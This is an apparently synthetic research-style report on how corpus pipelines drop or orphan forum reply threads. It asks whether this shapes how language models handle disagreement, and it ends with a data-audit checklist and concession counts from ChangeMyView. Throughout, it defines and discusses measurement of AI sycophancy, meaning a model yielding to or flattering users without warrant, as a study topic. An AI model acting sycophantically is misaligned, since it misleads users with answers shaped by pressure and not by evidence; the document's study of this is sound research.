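# What language models lose about disagreement and self-correction when reply threads are filtered out of training data

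## Reply threads, training stages and the behaviours at issue

A language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text. The text it learns from, called the training corpus, includes web pages, books, scientific papers, code and some online discussion. Unlike most articles, discussion sites show one person making a claim, another objecting, and the first having to respond. Many corpora lose some of these exchanges because the filters that clean the text delete replies or separate them from the messages they answer. It is an open question whether this loss changes how a finished model handles disagreement and its own mistakes.

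### A thread in five messages

In an invented thread from a cooking forum, Dana posts that pasta cooks faster in the mountains because water boils at a lower temperature there. Ravi replies that this is wrong and links to a university's guide to cooking at altitude, according to which water boils at about 95 °C at 1,500 metres and food takes longer to cook. Dana insists that dinner must still be ready sooner because the pot boils sooner. Mei answers that Dana saves a little time on heating the water but loses more on cooking the pasta, which softens more slowly at the lower temperature. Dana replies, "Fair enough, I was timing the wrong thing."

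These messages form a reply thread, which is a post and the tree of replies beneath it. Each reply is attached to the message it answers, called its parent message. Ravi replies directly to the opening post. The other three messages are nested replies, meaning replies to other replies. The parent of Mei's message, for example, is Dana's defence. Ravi and Mei each wrote a rebuttal, a reply that says the parent message is wrong and may give reasons. "Pushback" is a looser word for any such objection. Dana's last message is a concession, in which someone accepts an objection to what they said earlier. Dana conceded after the explanation that addressed Dana's actual reasoning, not after the link. A reader of the whole thread can learn that pattern, and perhaps a language model can too.

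### What prediction can teach

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next token, a word or a piece of a word. It assigns a probability to every token it knows. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that really came next and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that this token becomes slightly more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the quantity that training reduces is

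loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Everything here depends on what stands to the right of the bar. If the whole thread is one document, the model predicts Dana's "Fair enough" given the claim, the defence and both rebuttals, and it predicts better if its weights capture which objections tend to end an argument. If the concession is a document of its own, nothing stands before it. All the model can learn is that people sometimes open a message that way.

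A model can learn how people answer objections only from text in which the objection and the answer appear together. Storing the five messages as five separate documents keeps every word but separates the objections from their answers, because the messages will almost never end up side by side again in a corpus of billions of documents.

Novels, interviews and court transcripts also keep both sides of an exchange, as does a reply that quotes the sentence it disputes. How far such writing makes up for missing threads is an empirical question that cannot be answered by counting the missing replies.

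### From raw text to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. A base model continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Two more stages usually follow, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes by the text they use. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the base model on curated pairs of a prompt and a good response. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model typically learns to imitate the human judgements and then scores the first model's answers during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs themselves, without that second model.

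Real training recipes are messier. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training data are public at every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, of which roughly three quarters came from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs, 7% from code, and the rest from mathematical pages, papers and encyclopedic text. The mix has no separate source of discussion threads, so any threads in it came from web pages. The developers then ran "midtraining" on another 100 billion tokens, in which they deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning, followed by a shorter stage on long documents. SFT, DPO and a further round of reinforcement learning began only after these stages.

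Ettinger and colleagues had kept chats and question-answer pairs out of the main pretraining stage because such collections are too small to matter at that scale and have a disproportionate effect on test scores, which could spoil data ablations of other sources. A data ablation trains otherwise identical models on corpora that differ in one choice, to measure that choice's effect. A model labelled "base" may therefore already have trained on substantial assistant-style dialogue. Anyone who credits a behaviour to pretraining has to check whether that dialogue was included in the main stage or added later.

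### Sycophancy, disagreement, calibration and self-correction

Sycophancy means siding with or flattering the user when the evidence does not warrant it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. On their account, a model may reasonably give up a correct answer when a credible source contradicts it, but it makes a mistake if it gives in to an unsupported assertion, even if the assertion is true.

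Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, offer a test for sycophancy that requires three conditions. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or an objection; the response shifts towards it; and the shift damages the answer's factual grounding, its scrutiny of premises or some other part of what they call epistemic integrity. Warmth and politeness alone do not meet the test, nor does genuine agreement or changing an answer in light of new evidence.

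Researchers also separate two ways of yielding. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, give a model a short confession: the writer baked peanuts into cookies for a friend because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. They write the model's first verdict for it, that this was wrong, and then add a message from the user. Deference is how far the second verdict follows the side the user takes, so they compare a user who calls the act acceptable with one who calls it wrong. Capitulation is the extra abandonment of the first verdict under pressure:

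capitulation = P(verdict changes | objection) − P(verdict changes | neutral remark)

The subtraction matters because a second message can change a model's answer even when it contains no objection. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) also uses "defer" and "capitulate", but distinguishes them by timing. A model there defers to a claim already in the prompt when it first answers, and capitulates to an objection that arrives afterwards.

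Yao and colleagues also separate two things that a count of changed answers mixes together: how firmly the model held its answer and how far the user's claim moved it. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 80% and a wrong option 10%. The "gap" is the natural logarithm of 80/10, about 2.1. When the user endorses the wrong option, the probabilities move to 60% and 30%, and the gap shrinks by 1.4 to 0.7, but the answer does not change. A second model starts at 50% and 30%, a gap of only 0.5, so the same shift changes its answer. Counting changed answers would classify only the second model as sycophantic, although the claim moved both equally.

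A change under pushback can also be regressive, when a model gives up a correct answer, or progressive, when it replaces a wrong answer with a correct one. Yang and colleagues take this distinction from SycEval, an earlier benchmark. The labels are based on outcome, so they do not match Shapira and colleagues' standard of warrant. They are popular because scoring an outcome requires only an answer key, while assessing warrant takes judgement.

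Willingness to disagree includes not only resisting pressure but also telling a user that a claim is mistaken before any pressure is applied. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its model Claude should behave, asks for a model that is "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and it counts deliberately vague answers given to placate people as a breach of honesty. Such an answer need not endorse anything the user said, so a test that looks only for agreement could miss it.

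Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. If a model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence in each, about eighty should be correct. Developers also want calibration, or something close to it. The constitution states that Claude should avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, and OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a comparable document, lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the damage from an assistant's errors. When someone pushes back, a calibrated model should lower its confidence if the objection is good and keep it roughly the same if the objection is empty.

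Self-correction is a model noticing and fixing an error in its own output. In the strict, "intrinsic" form, the model does this without outside help. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) distinguishes this from revision guided by a search engine, a program's error message, a person or another model, because success with such help does not show that a model can find its mistakes alone. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, isolates the ability by placing the same error, that 1 + 1 is 3, in the user's message in one case and at the start of the model's own answer in the other. Both corrections require the same knowledge of arithmetic, but correcting its own answer also requires a tendency to retract what it has just written.

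A model can do well on one of these behaviours and badly on another. Suppose a model in Dana's place answers that pasta cooks faster in the mountains, with 99% confidence, and repeats that answer at 99% after a user supplies Ravi's link and Mei's explanation. A test that counts only surrendered answers would give it a perfect score because it never sided with the user, yet it is stubborn and badly calibrated. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model can look less sycophantic merely because it revises its answers less overall.

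Suppose a model correctly says that pasta takes longer to cook at high altitude, and a user objects that after twenty years of living there, they know it is done sooner. The model thanks the user, agrees that the water boils sooner, and explains why the pasta still needs longer. This reply is polite and firm, and nothing in it is sycophantic under Li and colleagues' test.

### Three ways to lose a reply

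A pipeline, the chain of programs that turns raw text into a corpus, may delete replies outright, for instance because they are short. If only Dana's opening post survives, the corpus contains a false claim about pasta and no sign that anyone objected. The facts in the rebuttals are lost too.

It may instead keep every reply but store each one by itself. Ravi's and Mei's messages then become orphaned replies, present in the corpus without their parent messages. Some of their content survives, such as the boiling point at 1,500 metres in Ravi's message, but Dana's "Fair enough" is close to useless on its own. The amount of text hardly changes, so someone who checks only the corpus's size will find nothing wrong.

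Alternatively, the pipeline keeps only replies with enough votes, so the site's readers decide what stays. Ravi's sourced rebuttal might collect forty votes, while the concession, at the bottom of a thread that most people have left, collects one and is removed. The remaining replies show people objecting but seldom conceding. Vote filters also create orphans. If readers vote down Dana's defence and the filter removes it, Mei's answer is left without its parent comment.

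*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports rules of all three sorts for the Reddit text in one open corpus. It may be possible to rejoin orphaned replies to their parents if the pipeline kept the identifiers that link them, but deleted replies have to come from the raw data.

### The hypothesis and its main rival

The hypothesis under test is that, other things equal, a model handles objections and errors worse if its pretraining corpus lacks intact reply threads. Such a model would give in more often to objections that offer no good reason, or reject good reasons more often. It would also catch fewer of its own mistakes, and its stated confidence would match its accuracy less closely. For the hypothesis to be true, the filters must remove exchanges that other text does not replace, base models trained without those exchanges must behave differently, and the difference must remain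 after instruction and preference tuning.

People in reply threads also refuse to back down, join in group attacks and flatter each other. Training on these exchanges could teach a model stubbornness or deference as easily as reasoned concession, so the direction of the effect depends on what the threads contain.

The main rival explanation is that later training sets these behaviours and the pretraining corpus matters little. Yang and colleagues describe preference tuning as the most common explanation for sycophancy: people who compare answers tend to favour the one that agrees with them, so the model learns to agree. They dispute this and trace sycophancy to pretraining and instruction tuning. Tsui attributes failures of self-correction to instruction-tuning data that hardly ever show an error being corrected. The rival explanation need not hold for every behaviour, since deference could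 come from one stage and capitulation from another. Yao and colleagues suspect that studies disagree partly because they measure these two behaviours differently.

Evidence that sycophancy begins in pretraining would not confirm the hypothesis either, because a model could learn it from advertising copy or customer-service pages, with reply threads playing no part. The direct test is to train the same model with and without reply threads, put both versions through the same later training, and compare them at each stage. Nobody appears to have published a data ablation of this kind that measures these behaviours, so for now both sides have to rely on evidence about individual steps in the proposed causal chain.

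## Finding where a data pipeline drops replies

The published documentation for several open corpora is detailed enough to trace a reply through most of a data pipeline. Readers can use it to check whether filters remove exchanges between people, but not whether other text makes up for the loss or how the loss affects a model.

### Where the threads come from

Developers get reply threads either from a site's own records or from a web crawl. The records usually include the ID of each comment's parent message, so a developer can rebuild the whole tree. A crawl stores pages as the site served them, with messages in display order and often only indentation to show which one answers which. Converting the page to plain text tends to remove that indentation.

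Soldaini and colleagues built the Reddit part of Dolma from 378 million posts dated December 2005 to March 2023, which they obtained through Pushshift, an archive of Reddit. This part came to 89 billion tokens, about 3% of the corpus.

The main pretraining mix of Dolma 3, the newer corpus behind the Olmo 3 models, gets threads only from web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97% of Dolma 3's documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Because the corpus is public, anyone can search it and count the pages from reddit.com or a particular forum. That count is a better guide to how many threads the corpus contains than any list of sources.

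Some replies never reach the crawl. Many sites keep crawlers out with robots.txt files, rate limits, or legal terms. Common Crawl also stores a page's code without running its scripts, so it misses comments that load only after the page has opened. Graf and colleagues nonetheless found that most user comments were present in the stored code. Forums also split long threads over several pages, which the crawl treats as unrelated documents, so a reply at the top of page two may be separated from the message it answers at the bottom of page one.

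Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, needs a separate check because it publishes its posts and the short comments beneath them in separate files. A program that reads only the posts will drop every comment without producing an error. A corpus that lists "Stack Exchange" as a source therefore may or may not include the comments, whose content the next section examines. For older corpora such as The Pile and RedPajama, readers can check the code that turned the site's files into training text.

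### Getting the text out of a web page

An extractor is a program that keeps the main content of a page's HTML and removes menus, advertisements and notices. Comments are hard for it to handle because they come in short blocks near the edge of the page, where sites also put links and boilerplate.

*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes how three widely used extractors differ. One of them, jusText, is meant to find full sentences. It cuts a page into blocks and judges each by its length, its density of links and its proportion of very common words such as "the" and "of", so it may drop a block that reads "Fair enough", or Ravi's rebuttal from the pasta thread if that is one line and a link. Resiliparse applies fast rules to the page's HTML tags. Trafilatura is designed to capture more kinds of content, including lists, tables and comments, and can fall back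 on jusText when its own rules fail.

Corpora use different tools to extract text from web pages. DCLM and Dolma 3 use resiliparse, FineWeb and RefinedWeb use trafilatura, and Nemotron-CC uses jusText. The original Dolma, C4 and RedPajama use the plain text that Common Crawl provides.

Li, Gardner and colleagues ran all three extractors on the same raw pages and applied the same filters to each result. Of the pages that survived filtering, 61% survived under only one extractor. In more than a quarter of the web domains with at least 50 surviving pages, a single extractor accounted for at least 60% of those pages. A forum could therefore be well represented in one corpus and nearly absent from another built from the same crawl. These figures cover pages of every kind, so a developer cannot use them to determine which extractor is best for threads.

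The same experiment shows that general language tests can fail to detect when an extractor badly damages one kind of content. Models trained on the three versions got similar scores on those tests. But when Li, Gardner and colleagues added pages with data tables to the training mix and tested the models on questions about tables, the models scored 11.9% with resiliparse, 3.7% with trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText. It is unknown whether the same happens with replies, but a developer can't rule it out from good scores on general tests.

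Trafilatura's *Core functions* lists the `include_comments` option as on by default. The source code shows that, with this option on, the program takes the comments out of the page, extracts the main text, and then puts the comments after it in the same document.

Turning the switch off has less predictable results. At this step the code deletes comment blocks only if the developer has also chosen the "precision" preset, which, according to Trafilatura's *Python usage*, prunes comments more aggressively. Otherwise the blocks stay in the page while the program searches for the main text, and some may end up in it. Turning the switch off can also remove short posts, because the program discards a page when both its main text and its comments fall below a minimum length. A two-line question with a long discussion underneath can normally pass because the discussion is long enough, but with the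 switch off the discussion's length counts as zero and the program may discard the whole page.

Corpus builders usually call trafilatura through a wrapper, their own code that passes settings to it and can override the default. Hugging Face's *DataTrove*, the library that contains the full recipe for FineWeb, lists trafilatura as its most commonly used extractor. That description omits the wrapper's setting for `include_comments`, which determines whether FineWeb was built to include article comments. Other wrappers keep the default. The one in NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html extractors.trafilatura* changes only the setting for duplicates, so it would leave comments on.

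A clear answer for FineWeb would cover only comments under articles. On a forum page, the posts are the content. Trafilatura may treat them as comments or as main text, depending on how the forum's code labels them, so the same setting can remove posts from one forum but not another. Developers should test article comments and forum posts separately.

### Length and votes in the Reddit part of Dolma

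Dolma's 2024 rules for Reddit are no longer current, but few developers have documented their rules for replies so precisely. Soldaini and colleagues removed every comment under 500 characters, or about 80 words. They set the minimum for submissions (opening posts) at 400 characters because the samples they read suggested that submissions were of higher quality. They also removed anything over 40,000 characters.

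Next, they removed comments with a score below three, counting upvotes minus downvotes. They chose this rule partly because low-scoring comments are more likely to be "deeply nested in a conversational thread" and partly because they are more likely to lead to emotionally charged discussion. For this report, the loss of nested replies is the rule's main drawback, since those replies are where people defend a claim, answer an objection or concede.

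The table applies both rules to the pasta thread, plus a sixth message in which a reader, Jo, agrees with Dana and tells a long story about a ski hut. The votes and lengths are invented, except for the length of Dana's concession, which is 42 characters.

| Message | Answers | Characters | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's opening post | – | 620 | 55 | kept |
| Ravi's rebuttal, with a link | Dana's post | 240 | 40 | removed: too short |
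| Dana's defence | Ravi | 310 | −4 | removed: too short, too few votes |
| Mei's explanation | Dana's defence | 780 | 12 | kept |
| Dana's concession | Mei | 42 | 1 | removed: too short, too few votes |
| Jo's story | Dana's post | 900 | 6 | kept |

The filtered thread contains a false claim, a story supporting it and Mei's reply, which still has the right physics, although the argument it rebuts is gone. The length rule removed the best-sourced rebuttal in the thread, which had 40 votes. After a comparison of formats, Dolma stored each surviving message as a separate document, so the model would not see Mei's explanation next to Dana's claim either.

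The two rules overlap, so a developer who tests them one at a time could easily conclude that neither does much harm. In this thread, dropping the vote rule alone would restore nothing, and dropping the length rule alone would restore Ravi's message but neither of Dana's. Only dropping both would restore the concession.

The order of filtering and joining also matters, because filtering messages before joining them into threads produces threads with missing messages. These rules checked each message separately. If they had checked the thread as a whole, its 2,892 characters would have been well within the length limits, and all six messages would have stayed together.

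Other rules removed replies regardless of their length or popularity. Soldaini and colleagues discarded posts that authors had deleted or moderators had removed, along with everything from a list of 26,123 banned or adult forums. When someone loses an argument and deletes their side of it, the replies are left without the posts they answered. The developers also removed any comment that contained an email address, an IP address or a phone number, although on ordinary web pages with only a few such details they just masked them. They removed toxic language sentence by sentence, so an angry rebuttal could lose the insult and keep the reasoning.

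### From crawled page to corpus

Replies on ordinary web pages go through different filters, which mostly assess the page as a whole. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comment platforms on 3.4% of them. To test extraction, they replaced the existing comments in copies of these pages with test comments averaging 37.5 words, then ran resiliparse, which kept 71.9% of the test comments. They then applied Dolma 3's filters to the extracted pages with their original comments, and 7.2% of those pages passed.

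Multiplying the three figures gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.072 ≈ 0.0018

So about 0.18% of all crawled pages would carry comments into the corpus. Leaving out the first factor gives the survival rate for pages that have comments, about 5.2%. The product is approximate because the middle figure comes from test comments and the last from natural ones. Comment pages make up more than 0.18% of the finished corpus, because most other crawled pages drop out as well.

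For pages with test comments, which survived filtering slightly less often, Graf and colleagues also report the losses at each stage. General rules about length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the filter for English, and 47.1% of the pages that remained passed the quality classifier. Much of the loss is therefore not specific to comments, since an English-language corpus excludes a Spanish blog's posts along with its readers' replies. If the filters act independently, the other two stages would let through about 13.6% of the pages without the language filter.

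Whether 5.2% is low depends on what share of ordinary pages survives filtering. The closest available comparison is *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which started with 1.64 trillion tokens of extracted web text and had 200 billion left, or about 12%, after general rules and deduplication. The matching figure for comment pages is also about 12% (28.8% of 40.4%), measured after the general rules and the English filter but before the quality classifier.

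The two figures match closely, but they are only roughly comparable because one counts tokens, the other counts pages, and the two pipelines used different rules. Still, the match gives no sign that general filters remove pages with comments more often than other pages. If they don't, a corpus such as Dolma 3 has far fewer comments than the web, but comments may not make up a much smaller share of it. That would weaken the case that filtering deprives models of examples of disagreement, at least for comments under articles. Running one pipeline on pages with and without comments would settle the question and take few resources.

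The 5.2% figure seems to apply to blog comments and offer little evidence about forums. In a breakdown by platform, WordPress, the software behind many blogs, appears on 85.2% of the pages with comments, while the forum programs phpBB and vBulletin together appear on less than 1%. This breakdown is only a rough guide. It counts more pages with comments than the main sample has pages of any kind, so it must rest on different data. Many blog comments are also single remarks to the author that nobody answers, so a surviving page with comments may not contain a reply thread.

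Some filters remove parts of a page and keep the rest. In the web part of Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues deleted paragraphs that did not end in punctuation, a rule that marked 22.73% of all characters for removal. The rule works well against menus and headings, and models trained on the filtered text did better on their tests than models trained on unfiltered text. But it would also delete "ok my bad" from the middle of a discussion and keep the other replies, a loss that a count of pages would miss.

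### What quality classifiers do to forums

A quality classifier is a small model that scores each page so that the developer can keep the highest-scoring ones. Wettig and colleagues sorted 200 billion tokens of filtered web text into 24 formats and examined how two such classifiers changed the mix of formats. Their "comment section" format also includes discussion forums and sites like Reddit, because the language model that labelled the pages could not reliably tell these apart. Sites such as Quora and Stack Exchange have a separate format.

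| Share of tokens | Before selection | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which estimates how educational a page is, roughly halves the share of comment sections. DCLM's classifier, which favors text resembling a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, raises that share by half. Both raise the share of question-and-answer forums. Quality filtering therefore does not always remove discussion, and its effect depends on which classifier a developer used.

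Shares can also mislead, because both classifiers discard most of the text. Wettig and colleagues kept about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens. Comment sections and forums held about 16.6 billion tokens before selection. FineWeb-Edu's classifier keeps about 1.3 billion of these and DCLM's about 3.7 billion, so even DCLM's, which favours discussion, removes more than three quarters of it. The share matters more to a developer who has plenty of web text and has to cut it anyway, while the absolute loss matters more to one who wants as many threads as possible.

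We also can't tell from the shares which discussions survive. Wettig and colleagues tested how much of each classifier's benefit came from changing the mixture of topics and formats. They copied the mixture but picked pages at random within each group. This recovered 84% of the average gain from FineWeb-Edu's classifier but only 35% of the gain from DCLM's, so DCLM's classifier depends much more on which pages it picks within each group. A classifier that looks for text like an assistant's answers might well choose threads where someone explains something patiently and pass over threads where two people argue. Nobody seems to have checked, though it could be done by reading a few hundred forum pages from either side of the cut-off.

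Developers who tune the data mixture directly face a similar problem. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mixture that would do best on two standard tests, one of knowledge and one of common sense. In the mixture they found, comment sections fell from 8.3% to 6.2% of the data, and question-and-answer forums rose from 0.8% to 2.8%. Neither test requires a model to respond to an objection, so a mixture chosen this way may still be wrong for teaching models to handle disagreement and correct themselves.

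Their method lets a developer remedy this by first deciding how many tokens each format should contribute and then applying the quality classifier within each format. The classifier then ranks forum pages only against other forum pages, so encyclopedia articles cannot displace them.

### Duplicates and rewriting

Deduplication removes repeated text, and its effect on replies depends largely on the size of the unit it compares. In the Reddit part of Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues compared whole messages. This removes jokes that people paste repeatedly, but it would also remove a bare "You're right, thanks" if the corpus already contained one. Dolma's length rule had already deleted such messages, but in a corpus without a length rule, deduplication would be especially likely to remove short concessions.

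Dolma's pipeline removed duplicates from its web data by comparing URLs, then whole pages, then paragraphs. Each step can damage a thread. Crawlers visit the same URL many times, and a discussion can grow between visits. If the pipeline keeps the earliest copy, it loses the answers that came later. Comparing whole pages is safer, although two copies of a growing thread will not match exactly, so both may stay in the dataset.

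Paragraph deduplication deserves the most suspicion. Soldaini and colleagues used it to target repeated boilerplate, such as the same byline under every article, and it removed 18.7% of paragraphs. But on many forums, people quote the sentence they are disputing and write their answer underneath. The quotation is an exact copy of a paragraph higher up the page, so the program would delete it. The answer would then appear without the sentence it disputes, which may be thirty messages earlier. How often this happens is an open question. The developers ran this step last because removing paragraphs can disrupt the analysis of content.

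A thread that passes one filter may still be removed by the next, so losses at different steps add up to more than one might expect. Soldaini and colleagues were surprised to find that their quality, content and duplicate filters overlapped little in what they removed.

Some newer pipelines use a language model to rewrite web text into cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on 300 pages, after inserting into each one a question and an answer that compared two products. A model rewrote the pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The claim survived on 65.3% of the pages, but remained in question-and-answer form on only 34.3%. Rewriting can therefore preserve a claim while removing the evidence that it was a reply, so an argument between two people might become a balanced paragraph that doesn't show who objected or who gave way. The test used very short exchanges and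 a single rewriting prompt, so the rate for real threads could be quite different.

### An audit list

The checks below are in the order a developer would meet them. Most need only the pipeline's code, a sample of raw data and a few days' work.

1. For each source of discussion, establish whether the raw data include comments and whether they identify parent messages. Record the number of direct and nested replies before any filter runs, since every later figure depends on it.
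2. Collect a few hundred threads by hand, among them article comments, forum pages, threads that run over several pages and replies that quote their parent. Run them through the entire pipeline and read what comes out.
3. Look up the extractor's settings in the code that calls it. For trafilatura this means the comment switch, the precision preset and the version number.
4. Save what each filter removes, together with the reason. Hugging Face's library has an option that writes rejected documents to disk. Test every rule on every reply, even after one has rejected it, and count the replies that fail more than one rule.
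5. Break survival down by depth in the thread and by length. A single average can look healthy while nearly all replies below the second level have gone.
6. Count the orphaned replies by looking up each parent identifier. Include replies whose parent the pipeline has stored in a different document.
7. Put pages without comments from the same crawl through the same filters, and compare the survival rates in the same unit.
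8. Measure the share and the absolute number of tokens in forums and comment sections before and after the quality classifier. Read samples from just above and just below the cut-off.
9. List the paragraphs that deduplication deletes most often and look for concessions and quotations among them. For pages that the crawler visited repeatedly, check which copy the pipeline kept.
10. If a language model rewrites the text, compare threads before and after, and note whether a reader can still tell who answered whom.

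## Measuring what the dropped replies contain

An audit can show how many replies a pipeline removes, but the loss matters for disagreement and self-correction only if many of those replies are rebuttals, corrections or concessions rather than jokes and thank-yous. A developer can check this by labelling a sample of the raw threads. Researchers have already counted such messages on ChangeMyView, Stack Overflow and Wikipedia's talk pages, though in studies of persuasion, software and encyclopedia editing rather than training data.

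### How to count rebuttals and concessions

The exchange is a more useful unit than the single message for measuring how often people concede. An exchange consists of a claim, a rebuttal and whatever the claim's author writes next. The share of messages that are concessions falls when a thread has more side conversations, even if the argument stays the same. The pasta thread contains two exchanges. Dana answers Ravi's rebuttal with a defence and Mei's with a concession, so Dana concedes in one exchange out of two, although only one message in five is a concession.

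Five labels cover most of what the claim's author can do. The examples are invented.

| Response to the rebuttal | Example |
|---|---|
| Accepts it | "Fair enough, I was timing the wrong thing." |
| Accepts part of it and keeps the claim | "True, the pasta softens more slowly, but the pot boils so early that I still win." |
| Defends the claim | "Dinner has to be ready sooner, because the pot boils sooner." |
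| Attacks the critic or changes the subject | "Have you ever even been up a mountain?" |
| Does not reply | – |

An unanswered rebuttal needs its own label because there is no response text to classify. A model can learn from it how people object, but not how they respond to objections.

Partial acceptance is hard to label, partly because linguists use "concession" in another sense. Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, studied what they call argumentative concessions, in which a writer grants someone else's point and then argues for something that conflicts with it, as in "I agree that the quality of the film matters, but both versions are good." This is a rebuttal that opens with agreement, since the writer takes back nothing they said earlier. A developer who counts every "I agree" as a concession will overstate how often people back down.

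Labellers find the distinction difficult too. Musi and colleagues had five crowd workers judge each of 2,440 passages, in two equal batches. Agreement between the workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.31 in one batch and 0.22 in the other. In a trial run, workers had also marked cases where a writer granted a point that nobody had made, so the team rewrote the instructions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?*, got much higher agreement, 0.72 on a similar scale. Two of the researchers developed the categories together on 100 comments, then labelled the full sample separately. Their task, sorting comments by purpose, may also have been easier.

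Zhang and colleagues labelled 384 comments of each kind they wanted to compare. That number comes from the standard formula for sample size,

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the share a researcher expects to find, m is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With p at 50% and m at five percentage points, n is 384. This is enough for rebuttals, which are common, but not for concessions. If about 1% of messages are concessions, a sample of 384 will contain about four of them, and a margin of five points is useless. Narrowing the margin to a quarter of a point takes about 6,100 messages.

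It's tempting to save work by searching for phrases such as "you're right" or "I stand corrected". Musi and colleagues built a list of 116 phrases for argumentative concessions and tried it on passages they had set aside. Fewer than half of the passages it flagged were real cases, and it found only a quarter of the real ones. A phrase search is still useful if the developer labels random samples from both sides of it:

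share of concessions = f × a + (1 − f) × b

Here f is the share of messages that the search flags, a is the share of flagged messages that are concessions, and b is the share of unflagged messages that are concessions. Suppose f is 2%, a is 40%, and b is 0.5%. Concessions then make up 0.8% + 0.49%, or about 1.3%, of all messages. Counting only the flagged concessions would miss more than a third of them.

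### ChangeMyView: one comment in 87

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They must give their reasons in at least 500 characters and be ready to answer challengers within three hours. A poster whose view has shifted replies to the comment that changed it with a delta (Δ) and explains what changed. Each delta therefore identifies a rebuttal that worked and the concession that followed.

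*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) covers the forum's discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. Its main dataset has 18,363 threads, with about 1.11 million messages from almost 70,000 people, and a separate test set has 2,263 threads with about 146,000 messages. One thread the paper presents as typical is about tontines, schemes that divide a yearly payout among surviving members. One challenger changed the poster's mind with a single comment. Another started earlier and argued with the poster for much longer. Both stayed polite, but neither gave way.

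The best count of deltas for this corpus comes from Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, who removed threads started by moderators or by the system. They report 11,643 deltas among 1,017,724 comments:

11,643 / 1,017,724 ≈ 1.14%

About one comment in 87 earned a delta. Posters award deltas by replying, so replies that concede with a delta are about equally rare. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022) reports a similar rate in a corpus more than five times as large, where posters and other users marked roughly 1% of 5.8 million replies as having changed a view.

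Concessions are more common when counted by thread. Tan and colleagues looked at discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster, and found that about 30% of the posters changed their minds. Keeping threads intact would therefore preserve a marked concession in almost a third of these discussions, whereas splitting them into separate comments would leave one in about every 87 documents, without the argument that led to it. Nabhani and colleagues put the median length of the forum's comments at 59 words, so Dolma's minimum of about 80 words would delete more than half of them.

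The delta is a rough measure of concession. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, point out that it misses changes of mind that are partial, private or delayed. A poster may accept an objection to one argument but keep the overall view and award nothing. However, under the forum's rules, posters are supposed to award a delta even when their view has changed only "in some way", which means that many deltas mark a refinement rather than a reversal. People probably accept some objection in well over 1% of messages and abandon a position in less than 1%.

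ChangeMyView is also an unusually good place to find concessions. Its posters have volunteered to hear the other side, and its rules forbid being rude or accusing a poster of being unwilling to change their view. Freeborn and colleagues warn that this moderation makes the exchanges unusually cooperative. Outright concessions are probably even rarer on ordinary forums, where people are more hostile and haven't agreed to hear the other side.

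### Which challengers succeed

In discussions that drew at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. The advantage remained among people commenting on the forum for the first time, so it is not just a result of experienced members spotting new posts sooner. A pipeline that keeps only the start of a long thread will therefore over-represent successful rebuttals and lose many that failed.

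Tan and colleagues counted how many times a challenger replied in exchanges between only that challenger and the poster. Some back-and-forth was associated with better odds of a delta, but at five replies the success rate was about one in 3,000, and none of the 129 challengers who wrote six or more replies succeeded. The last result is weak evidence on its own, because 129 failures in a row would still happen about 7% of the time if one in fifty such exchanges succeeded. The low success rate at five replies makes it much more convincing.

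The long exchanges are mostly those in which the early replies had already failed, because a challenger who succeeds with the second reply has little reason to write a sixth. So these numbers are not evidence that arguing for longer makes people stubborn. For training data, the cause matters less than the result. In the forum's longest two-person arguments, which contain its most deeply nested replies, someone almost always holds a position to the end.

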